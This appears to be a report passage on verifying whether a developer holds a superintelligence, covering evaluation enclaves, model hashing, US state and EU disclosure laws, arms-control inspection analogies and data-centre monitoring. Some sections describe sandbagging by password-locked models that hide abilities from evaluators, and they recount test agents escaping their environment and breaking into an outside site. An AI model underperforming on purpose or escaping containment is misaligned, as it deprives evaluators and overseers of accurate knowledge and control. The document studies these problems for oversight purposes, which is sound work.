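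A verifier trying to confirm a superintelligence should therefore bring real problems from its own work, which the developer is unlikely to have seen. But a program can't grade such work by simply comparing answers. Experts would have to read it, so the enclave would have to release whole documents instead of a score, and the developer would reveal more.

A low score may also result from sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test by a model or its developer. A developer has a reason to sandbag if it wants to stay below a regulatory threshold, but not if it wants to prove its strength. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues trained models to hide particular abilities unless the question contained a password, so an evaluator who doesn't know the password sees an ordinary weak model.

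*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well experts could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models, some of which were sandbagging, and a second team could not reliably tell which. Questioning alone failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one, and examining the models' internal activity was more promising but still unreliable. Further training worked better, and even a single correct example of the task was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. But it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

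That ambiguity matters if the evaluator wants to accuse someone, but much less if it only wants to know what the system can do. But the training requires access to the weights, which a remote evaluator doesn't have. In principle, an enclave could run the evaluator's training program on the hidden weights and then delete the altered copy. This would take more computing power than asking a set of questions, and the developer would have to approve a much more intrusive program.

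### Tying the tested model to the one in use

A developer may offer users a different model from the one the evaluator tested. Schnabl and colleagues use hashes to check that the two match. After a test, the enclave signs a statement linking the hash of the weights, the hash of the test and the result, and publishes it in a public log. When the developer later offers the model to users, a second enclave loads the weights, computes their hash, and stops if it doesn't match the log. Each user then receives an answer with a signed statement showing that the answer came from the model with the logged test result.

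South and colleagues do this without enclaves. A user keeps an answer and later challenges the developer to prove that weights with the published hash could have produced it. If a developer secretly used another model for 5 percent of its answers, 100 random challenges would have about a 99.4 percent chance of exposing it. The developer needs to generate proofs only for the answers that users challenge, which makes the slowdown manageable.

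Changing even one weight changes the hash, and developers alter their models often. They may also compress a model before offering it to the public. The enclave in *Attestable Audits* can do the compression and sign a statement that the compressed weights came from the original ones. The evaluator would still have to test the compressed model to find out whether it is as capable as the original.

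A system's abilities depend heavily on the setup around its weights, as GPT-6.2 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 show. The published hash should therefore also cover the instructions, the tools and the number of attempts. An evaluator should also ask for the hashes of all the candidates before testing begins. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which one leading company tried 27 private variants of its models on a public leaderboard and then published the best score.

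All these methods check only the models that a developer chooses to submit. A company could pass every challenge about its public model while its researchers used a stronger one that no evaluator had tested. Proofs about how a model was trained, rather than about its answers, might help account for the computing power needed to train the hidden one.

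## Who outside the company is told today?

No US law requires a company to let outsiders test a model it uses only internally. But since January 2026, the largest developers have had to send a California office regular summaries of the dangers they see in using such models internally. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. The summaries are confidential and concern risk, so a developer could probably comply with all three laws without saying that it had built a superintelligence.

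### California's confidential summaries

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Anyone who starts such a training run is a "frontier developer", even if they never release the model.

Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers, those whose revenue (including that of affiliated companies) exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk, including the risk from models it uses internally. It must also publish a report on each new model when it deploys the model, meaning when it makes the model available to a third party for use. Giving a model to outside evaluators or using it within the company doesn't count as deployment.

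Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the public can't obtain them under the state's public records law. State officials may forward incident reports and employees' complaints to the legislature or the federal government, but the provision that allows this doesn't mention the summaries.

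The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control. Risks from lawful federal government activity don't count. A developer that believed its superintelligence was well contained could therefore report a low risk. It wouldn't have to give the model's test scores or compare the model with those on sale.

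*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and others, describes SB 53 as an arrangement in which government trusts companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, but verifies their claims. The act relies much more on trust than on verification. It gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to test a model, enter a building or demand the full assessment behind a summary. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it.

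Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so if a spy copied an unreleased superintelligence, the developer might not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt.

In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (August, 2026), the AI auditor Anna August recounts that OpenAI's test agents escaped their closed environment in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Internal teams had seen warning signs for weeks before outsiders knew. California's deadline would apply to a loss of control like this one only if the break-in caused injury or catastrophic damage, or if the agents had deceived their developer in a way that materially raised the risk of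 catastrophe.

Revenue is also a poor guide to who might own a secret superintelligence. A well-funded start-up that sold nothing would not have to give the state a framework or summaries. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the act's fines apply only to large developers.

### New York and Illinois

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this but shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred. Developers send their summaries of internal risk to a new office in the Department of Financial Services every three months, or on another schedule the office agrees to. The office may share the summaries with other government bodies.

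Large developers must also register with the office and renew every two years. They must give their names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but not a list of their models. The act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. If a company built and ran a secret model entirely in Texas, the act wouldn't cover that model, even if the company sold other models in New York. California's law has no such limit, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows.

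From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year under SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this a duty "with no analog in California or New York law". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the text printed before final passage, sets out how the audit would work. The auditor may see all materials reasonably needed for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. To protect its secrets, the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid notes or copies. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings.

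The company then publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Even the state agency and the attorney general receive the report with redactions, so the auditor may be the only outsider who reads the sensitive parts. The auditor judges whether the company followed its own framework and met the law's requirements. This could expose a missing risk assessment for an internal model, but the auditor's task does not include searching for models that the company has left out of its records.

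| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover a wholly internal model? | Yes, for large developers | Yes, if partly built or run in the state | Yes, for large developers | Mostly no |
| Who receives the information? | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency | European Commission |
| Routine reports on internal use | Every 3 months, or as the company chooses | Every 3 months, or as agreed | Every 3 months, or as agreed | None specific to internal use |
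| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code |
| Mandatory outside audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 | No |

State lawmakers chose rules that companies could accept fairly easily. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign and voluntary rules, found that the most demanding bills failed while modest ones "that mirror industrial practice" became law.

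### The European exemption

Developers report directly to regulators under the EU's AI Act, while California's reports are public, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). EU officials must keep trade secrets confidential. But most of the act's duties apply only when a developer places a model on the European market. Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory preamble, exempts a developer's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others, and if this use doesn't affect people's rights.

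A model that only proves theorems for its owner's mathematicians would probably be exempt. A model that writes the code for the company's next commercial product is harder to classify, because its work may be essential to that product.

A developer that plans to sell a model in Europe must notify the Commission sooner, within two weeks of learning that the model has passed or will pass the 10²⁵ threshold. This can happen while the model is still in training. The Commission could then know that a very large model was coming without knowing what it could do.

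A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Companies that sign it agree to assess risks throughout a model's development and to give the Commission a full report at about the time the model goes on sale. The code calls for risk tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities", but Bello notes that each company sets its own. The code is stricter about theft than the American state laws are. Signatories promise to report a serious security breach, such as the copying of a model's weights, within five days, even if nobody is hurt.

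### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three bills that would give the federal government more information, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ greatly in how they would treat a model that never leaves the company.

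Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would reveal the least. The July version, which Trahan has since revised, would require a large developer's published framework to cover its "deployment and internal-use decisions" (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026). Outsiders would learn how the company makes these decisions, but not necessarily which models it has decided to use.

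Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, only release triggers this requirement, so a company that kept a superintelligence for itself might never need to apply. Both this bill and the FRONTIER Act rely on independent organizations to do the checking.

The SAFE AI Act would go much further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any internal or external deployment. It is the only one of the three that would clearly give government testers access to a model nobody outside the company had used. The evaluators would also see far more of the company's work than they would through an enclave. The bill would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. To do that, officials would have to know what the latest internal model could do.

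Two Democrats and a Republican released an outline of AI safety legislation on November 19, 2026. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies "write their own rules" while their models break out of test environments. Most of the bill's measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

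### Voluntary access

Until Congress acts, federal officials depend largely on agreements with AI companies. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give what is now the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to major new models before and after public release. The British government's AI Security Institute also relies on companies' consent, so Anthropic could decline to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Agreements tied to release dates don't specify how soon, if ever, officials will hear about a model that the company doesn't plan to sell.

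The Trump administration has set up its own voluntary system for frontier models by executive order. The order leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide how much training compute brings a model into the system, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The system may be less voluntary than it sounds. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize what the administration already does, and they report that a White House task force has given developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

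In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups complained in a letter to Senate leaders that outsiders, including Congress, know very little about the abilities of unreleased models. California officials do receive some information, but those senators have no right to read it.

The most ambitious voluntary effort so far is METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, on the danger of AI companies losing control of their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part. Ajeya Cotra, who helped run the project, described its limits in *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026). Every question METR sent the companies had to be obviously connected to the risk that models would pursue the wrong goals. METR could ask whether any models reasoned in a private code instead of English, and all four companies said no, but it couldn't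 ask a company to "describe your training process in detail".

The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the questionnaire answers before METR received them. The companies could also redact anything METR wanted to share, so for months only a few people at METR could see and discuss everything. When a wider group of experts joined the discussion, they raised many considerations that the small group had missed. Secrecy therefore made the analysis worse as well as keeping facts from the public. The questionnaire was also poorly suited to finding surprises, because the evaluators had to know what they were worried about before they asked.

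Cotra would prefer a rule under which outside scientists, including those at rival companies, could see all AI research and run their own experiments. The weights would stay hidden, even from the company's own researchers. This would make it far easier to learn what an unreleased model can do, but it would expose nearly every secret except the weights. Cotra concedes that it would destroy extremely valuable intellectual property and expects a compromise in which auditors get more limited access.

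### Employees who speak up

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its official answers. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

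The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineers who trained the model may not qualify, though an older California law protects any worker who reports a legal violation. A protected employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act on the report. The act doesn't protect a report to a newspaper or a foreign government.

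The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that there is a danger or a violation. The act does not protect someone who reveals that the company has a superintelligence but thinks it is safe and the paperwork is in order. The state keeps employees' reports out of public records, and from 2027 the attorney general will publish only anonymized totals and similar information about the reports.

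Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says that the Illinois law creates similar protections and confidential reporting channels. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so an employee in New York must rely on more general laws. Whistleblowers matter even more when a company or state hides an entire project, because there are no official reports to compare with the whistleblowers' accounts.

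### A panel to verify a declaration

One known contract has provided for outsiders to check a claim very close to "we have a superintelligence". In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work, so it is a lower bar than superintelligence.

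OpenAI was to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end on confirmation or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore had a large financial incentive to declare AGI early, and the panel protected Microsoft from a premature claim. Microsoft's research rights also covered models that OpenAI intended only for internal use, which gave a business partner a stronger claim to those models than most governments had.

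The announcement didn't name the experts, define AGI or explain how the panel would test for it. The panel would have met only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it would not have helped if OpenAI had reached AGI and kept it secret. In April 2026 the two companies revised their agreement, and OpenAI's payments now run through 2030 regardless of its technical progress. It is unclear whether the revised agreement keeps the panel, but a verdict would no longer end the payments.

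### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments have neither a contract with a leading developer nor the power to make laws that bind one. Bello argues that Canada and Europe need their own way to see models they can't access. The American state laws offer them little. California's list of bodies that may receive incident reports includes the federal government and state agencies but no foreign government. New York's wording, "other governmental entities", leaves the decision to the state office.

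National rules on this point have also weakened in the two leading AI powers. Bello recounts that US developers once had to tell the government about any model whose training compute passed a certain threshold, but Washington withdrew that order in 2025. It no longer requires these reports, so foreign governments can't ask it to share them. China's 2023 draft rules covered unreleased systems, but the final version exempted them.

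Bello wants Canada and the EU to demand this knowledge together at their summit in Montreal. In return, they could offer access to a very large market, which might persuade a company that wants to sell its models there. They would have less to bargain with if the company preferred to keep its best model at home.

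## How have arms inspectors checked secret objects?

A country with no frontier developer could still negotiate a right to inspect other countries' developers. Arms-control negotiators have made such bargains for decades, often over objects that their owners would not show to anyone. Their hardest case is the nuclear warhead, because an inspector who opened one would learn how to build it as well as whether it was real. The owner wants the inspector to learn only that the warhead is genuine.

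Treaties between Washington and Moscow have so far avoided this problem by counting missiles, submarines and bombers, and dealing with nuclear warheads only indirectly (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*). The last of those treaties has expired, and the next would probably have to count the warheads themselves, including those in storage. Laboratories have worked for decades on ways to check warheads, but no treaty has used any of them yet.

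Inspectors did use radiation in an easier case. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although their first stages were identical, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so inspectors could rule out an SS-20 by measuring the neutrons coming through a closed canister.

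### Information barriers

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium emit neutrons and gamma rays that pass through a container, so inspectors can measure them to identify what is inside. A detailed measurement could also reveal how much material a warhead contains and how its parts are arranged. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement and keeps it secret, but shows the inspector an agreed result, such as a green or red light.

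Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such a device for plutonium. According to Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, it checked whether the container held plutonium, whether there was more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether the proportion of the isotope plutonium-240 was low enough for weapons. In 2000, American scientists showed Russian officials another device, which checked six properties. Russian scientists demonstrated their own device to a joint audience in 2009.

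A cheat knows from the agreed limits exactly what to build. Suppose a real warhead contained 4 kilograms of plutonium. Its owner could put 2.1 kilograms in a can, get a green light and keep the rest. The inspectors could insist on a range of 3.9 to 4.1 kilograms, but then a green light would reveal almost exactly how much plutonium the design uses.

Both sides must also trust the device. The inspector may suspect that a device built by the owner has a hidden switch that turns the light green, and the owner may suspect that one built by the inspector has a hidden memory that stores the measurement. For one later version, American engineers bought ordinary commercial parts without telling the sellers their purpose, and chose among them at random. This makes tampering harder, but Yan and Glaser still regard hidden switches and leaks as serious obstacles.

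A secure enclave that runs a secret test on a secret model is also an information barrier. It raises the same suspicion, especially when the model's owner hosts the enclave, as Google did in the Gemini trial.

### Comparison with a trusted warhead

Inspectors can avoid fixed limits by comparing each object with a warhead they already trust. They record the trusted warhead's radiation as a template, and a device then reports whether each object matches it. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes a system from Sandia National Laboratories whose template is only 16 numbers, each a count of gamma rays in one energy band. The Pantex weapons plant in Texas has used the system's predecessor since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in containers. In a blind trial, another American system told apart 16 types of weapons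 and components.

A half-empty can would fail a comparison with the template, but the template is a secret that somebody must store safely. The inspectors also need a first warhead they can trust, which specialists call the "golden warhead". They could pick one at random from the missiles on active duty, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies.

### A measurement that shows nothing

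In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed a comparison in which nobody records the secret measurement. The inspector shines neutrons through an object onto a set of detectors. Denser parts block more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside. But before the inspection, the owner secretly loads each detector with the number of counts that a real warhead would block.

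Suppose 1,000 neutrons would reach each of three detectors if nothing stood in the way:

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons that pass through a real warhead | 300 | 700 | 450 |
| Counts the owner loads beforehand | 700 | 300 | 550 |
| Total for a real warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Neutrons that pass through a fake | 420 | 700 | 450 |
| Total for the fake | 1,120 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

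The inspector sees only the totals. A real warhead gives a total of 1,000 at every detector, the same as unloaded detectors would record in an empty room, so the inspector learns nothing about the design. The fake gives a different total at the first detector.

The owner could cheat by loading 580 into the first detector, so that the fake also produces 1,000. To prevent this, the owner must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the trusted warhead and which on the new object. If the owner prepares one honest set and one dishonest set, there is a 50 percent chance that each is used on the object it suits. The chance of getting away with this five times in a row is about 3 percent. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence after five rounds at 95 percent.

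Random variation could also reveal the secret. Neutrons arrive irregularly, so a total that averages 1,000 typically varies by about 32, the square root of 1,000. If the owner loaded exactly 700 counts into the first detector every time, only the 300 neutrons passing through the warhead would vary, so the total would vary by only about 17. An inspector who took enough readings could then work out the 300. The owner therefore uses neutrons to load the detectors too, so the loaded counts also vary and every total varies by about 32.

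In 2012, Glaser, Barak and Goldston simulated an earlier version in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. The simulated version detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium from a warhead's core and the replacement of the plutonium with lead.

### Laboratory tests

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of the idea with real neutrons but no warhead. The researchers arranged two-inch cubes of steel and aluminum under a cover and placed seven detectors behind them. Each detector contained tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike. The detectors had no electronics, so neither side could hide a program in them.

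An arrangement identical to the reference gave totals scattered randomly around 1,191 bubbles, as the theory predicted. The team then tried four fakes, and three of them, made by reversing the arrangement, adding a steel cube or removing one, produced obvious differences. The fourth, which replaced a steel cube with an aluminum one, was harder to detect because it produced a difference large enough to occur by chance only about 1.3 percent of the time. The team recommended stricter limits or repeated tests for changes that small.

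They also calculated that if an owner presents nine fakes alongside one real warhead, and each comparison has a 10 percent chance of missing a mismatch, the best cheating strategy succeeds 19 percent of the time. An independent second round would reduce that to under 4 percent.

Other groups have used different physics. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) reports tests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which the signal also passes through a foil containing warhead materials in amounts the inspector doesn't know. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes a similar filter that leaks a small amount of information. Inspectors can work out the combined mass of the object and the filter, which gives them an upper limit on the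 object's mass. Adding an extra kilogram or two of plutonium to the filter makes that limit too high to be useful.

*Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) reports twenty laboratory trials of an imager that raises an alarm if two items differ. The alarm rates agreed with the team's models, and the team judged the rates high enough to encourage compliance. The physics therefore seems sound. Mayhew and colleagues worry more about how complex these systems are and how unfamiliar they are to the diplomats who would have to accept them.

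### The empty container

A panel at Sandia reviewed the 2014 proposal and found that the method shows only that objects are identical (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015, *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*). If a country presented a hundred identical empty containers, all of them would pass, however good the detectors were. Inspectors still need a golden warhead that they trust for some other reason, such as where they found it.

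The panel also doubted that the two sides would behave the way cryptography textbooks assume. Countries that sign a treaty usually want other countries to believe the result too, but a proof like Blum's can't convince them. An owner might deliberately fail a test to keep others unsure of what it has. The panel recalled that Saddam Hussein said he had wanted Iraq's neighbors to think he had nuclear weapons.

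A Chinese team has tried to verify warheads without a golden warhead. In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm Based on Interactive Zero Knowledge*, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) simulated many warheads and fakes and trained a neural network to tell them apart using scrambled neutron readings. The network also accepts loose pieces of uranium as a warhead if they have the right mass and enrichment. The team intended this because they wanted to confirm that enough bomb material was present without determining its shape. But a country could then hand over loose uranium and keep its finished weapons.

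### Managed access and challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, relies more on rules than on instruments. An ordinary chemical plant could make some of the weapons the treaty bans, so inspectors must enter factories with legitimate trade secrets. Under a procedure called managed access, the host lets inspectors in but limits what they see. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical tests to the presence or absence of listed substances. It may also let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of visiting them all. A host that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern another way.

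Some of these methods would work badly for AI. Logging off the computers, for example, would hide what the inspectors had come to see. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that inspectors interview a developer's staff, audit its documents and training records, and possibly review its code. Those inspectors could remember training ideas after they leave, just as departing employees can.

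The convention also allows any member to demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The accused country can't refuse, and the treaty's Executive Council can block the request only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. No country has ever demanded such an inspection. Demanding one would be a public accusation, often based on secret intelligence, and the accuser would look foolish if inspectors found nothing. The threat may still have deterred some cheating, but no one can tell from the record how much.

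The inspection deadlines suit chemical weapons better than software. The host may keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. The operators of a chemical plant would struggle to remove every trace of a nerve agent in that time, but a developer with a ten-gigabit connection could send a one-terabyte model to another site in about 13 minutes and then erase the original.

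Even friendly governments find inspections difficult. The United States and Britain rehearsed dismantling a warhead in 2010 and 2011, with participants playing hosts and inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that the exercise showed the two sides could easily lose confidence in the process.

### Three inspections or seven?

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven, as Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*.

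Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt each government could accept, not results from seismology. If the instruments had recorded 100 unexplained tremors a year, one of which was a secret test, inspectors who chose sites at random would have had a 3 percent chance of visiting the right one under Khrushchev's offer and a 7 percent chance under Washington's. Better clues about where to look would have raised both figures, but no calculation could determine which was enough. Inspections also gave the visitors a chance to spy. The talks failed to produce a full ban, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection.

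A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but nobody knew how practical this was. Given this uncertainty, opponents of a full ban emphasized how much a cheat might hide, while supporters emphasized how hard it would be to dig and conceal the cavity.

How much doubt a government can accept also depends on what a violation could achieve. Mayhew and colleagues note that hiding 10 percent of 4,000 warheads matters much less than hiding 10 percent of 100, and that one or two hidden warheads could matter a great deal if everyone else had none. A ban on superintelligence would allow none from the start, so it would probably need stricter checks than most past treaties.

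### Why inspection is hard to agree on

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose argument Daley summarizes, think arms control is so rare because inspections that reassure a government can also help it spy on its rival. A government will sign only if it can see enough to tell whether its rival is complying, but that access can also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a war. For example, an up-to-date list of missile locations that helps inspectors count the missiles would also help generals target them.

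Two sides can therefore agree only if the access one needs is no more than the other can safely allow. If one government needs ten visits a year and the other can't risk more than six, they won't agree even if neither plans to cheat. The problem is worst when satellite images don't show enough and forbidden work happens alongside permitted work. Missile silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, whereas a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

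Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40 percent of arms-control agreements have no oversight at all. This supports the theory only loosely. Some governments may have left out oversight because inspection was too risky, but others may have thought the agreement wasn't worth the expense of checking.

Mark Daley, a professor and the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, applies this history to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare any training run above a certain amount of compute in advance and let monitors check it. The agreement wouldn't limit what either country could build, but it would warn each of them about what the other was doing. Daley gives three warnings:

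- **Evidence of compliance comes mixed with secrets.** Monitors who check the size of a training run might also learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power and which sites do military work.
- **Better monitoring can mean better spying.** An AI system that can spot a forbidden run can also combine harmless-looking records with satellite images and hiring data to work out a laboratory's plans. Future systems may learn even more from the same stored records.
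- **Politicians decide how much checking is enough.** Opponents of an agreement can present every imaginable way to cheat as proof that nobody could verify it.

Daley mainly argues that solving one of these problems can make another worse. A country that fears spying will hand over less data, which leaves its rival with more doubt. The rival's politicians then demand stricter checks, which require more access and so increase the fear of spying. A more powerful sensor could therefore make an agreement less likely.

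He proposes to slow this cycle by designing monitoring that lets the inspected country check exactly what information leaves, and by having a trusted panel test ways to cheat before politicians argue about them. He concedes that nobody knows whether the monitoring design would work against a hostile state.

Past treaties suggest that the cycle isn't inevitable. The first American and Soviet limits on missiles were checked entirely by satellites and other intelligence. By 1987 the two countries had agreed to let inspectors into missile bases, and a treaty signed in 1991 included a 74-page inspection protocol. They were rivals throughout, but both governments wanted those agreements, and Daley's argument assumes a similar shared interest. He warns that a country might not want to give its rivals any notice if it expected a small lead in AI to become a lasting monopoly.

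### How AI differs from a warhead

Plutonium emits radiation that its owner cannot turn off, but a model's ability has no physical signature. A superintelligence's weights could fill the same number of disks as a mediocre model's, and no detector held next to the disks could distinguish them. Chips give off heat and use electricity, but this shows only that they are running.

A model, unlike a warhead, can also be copied. An inspector who watches a country take apart a warhead knows that the country has one fewer. Some proposals would track declared warheads with seals and sensors without examining them, which works because a warhead can be in only one place at a time. But if a developer deletes a model in front of an inspector, an identical copy may still exist elsewhere, so a limit on the number of copies would be almost impossible to check with these methods.

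Inspectors can compare two models much more easily than two warheads, because they only have to compare the models' hashes. But they would still need a trusted example, and there isn't one for the first superintelligence. Even after outsiders had tested one thoroughly, its hash wouldn't help them recognize a second superintelligence with different weights.

The golden warhead suggests a partial solution. Inspectors might trust a warhead taken from an active missile because its owner relies on it. They could also test a machine, chosen at short notice, on which a company's researchers were using its best model. A company would be unlikely to run its most valuable research on a weak model for long to deceive an inspector. This wouldn't prove that the model was a superintelligence, but it would make it harder for the company to prepare a special system for the test.

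Software also gives inspectors one large advantage, because they can run it. They can't explode a warhead to test it, so physicists have to infer what it would do from its materials and shape. With an AI model, inspectors can pose a hard problem and see whether the model finds the answer. Other inspectors can repeat the test with new problems, since testing the model doesn't destroy it. Unlike a warhead, however, a model might deliberately underperform.

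## Can declared data centers be monitored without exposing their models?

A developer can copy a finished model in minutes, but training a leading one takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Inspectors can count chips and measure how heavily they are used. Most plans for monitoring AI therefore start with declared data centers, which their owners have reported to the verifier and opened to agreed checks.

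Chips are easier to track than the other things a developer needs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that electricity has too many other uses, and that data and algorithms take up very little space. Advanced chips also come from few companies. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, ASML alone makes the machines needed to print them, and three firms make the high-speed memory that goes with them (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). Inspectors could in principle follow every new AI chip from the factory to the data center.

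Shavit (2023) proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and that developers keep the records they would need to prove how they trained those weights. Inspectors would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could secretly gather enough for a large training run.

### Four checks and six ways to make them

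Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, divide the verifier's job into four checks:

- The operator really did the work it declared.
- That work followed the agreed rules.
- The declared data centers did no other large job.
- Nobody is hiding another large data center or collection of chips.

A cheater has to beat only one of the four checks, so the system is about as reliable as its weakest check. "Large" here means thousands of advanced chips working for several months, so smaller users aren't monitored. The first check is enough for a developer that only wants to prove it trained a particular model, but a rival government that fears a second, stronger model needs all four.

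The checks can draw on six largely independent sources of evidence, which Baker and colleagues call layers. Each layer could in principle serve all four checks, so the others may still work if one fails.

| Layer | How it would work | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign a record of the work they do | The chips' designer and manufacturer, and the chips' resistance to tampering |
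| Network taps | Devices record data passing between machines | The taps, and the absence of any cable that avoids them |
| Physical sensors | Meters compare chips' power use with the declared work | The sensors, and estimates of how much work the power could have done |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations | That someone knows of a violation and dares to report it |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | That those who know can't all lie convincingly |
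| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | The agencies, whose evidence other countries can't easily check |

Chips offer the most detailed view of the work but are the hardest part to secure. Many security flaws in a chip can't be fixed after it is made, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors avoid much of this problem because the verifier can choose their design and supplier and add them to existing machines.

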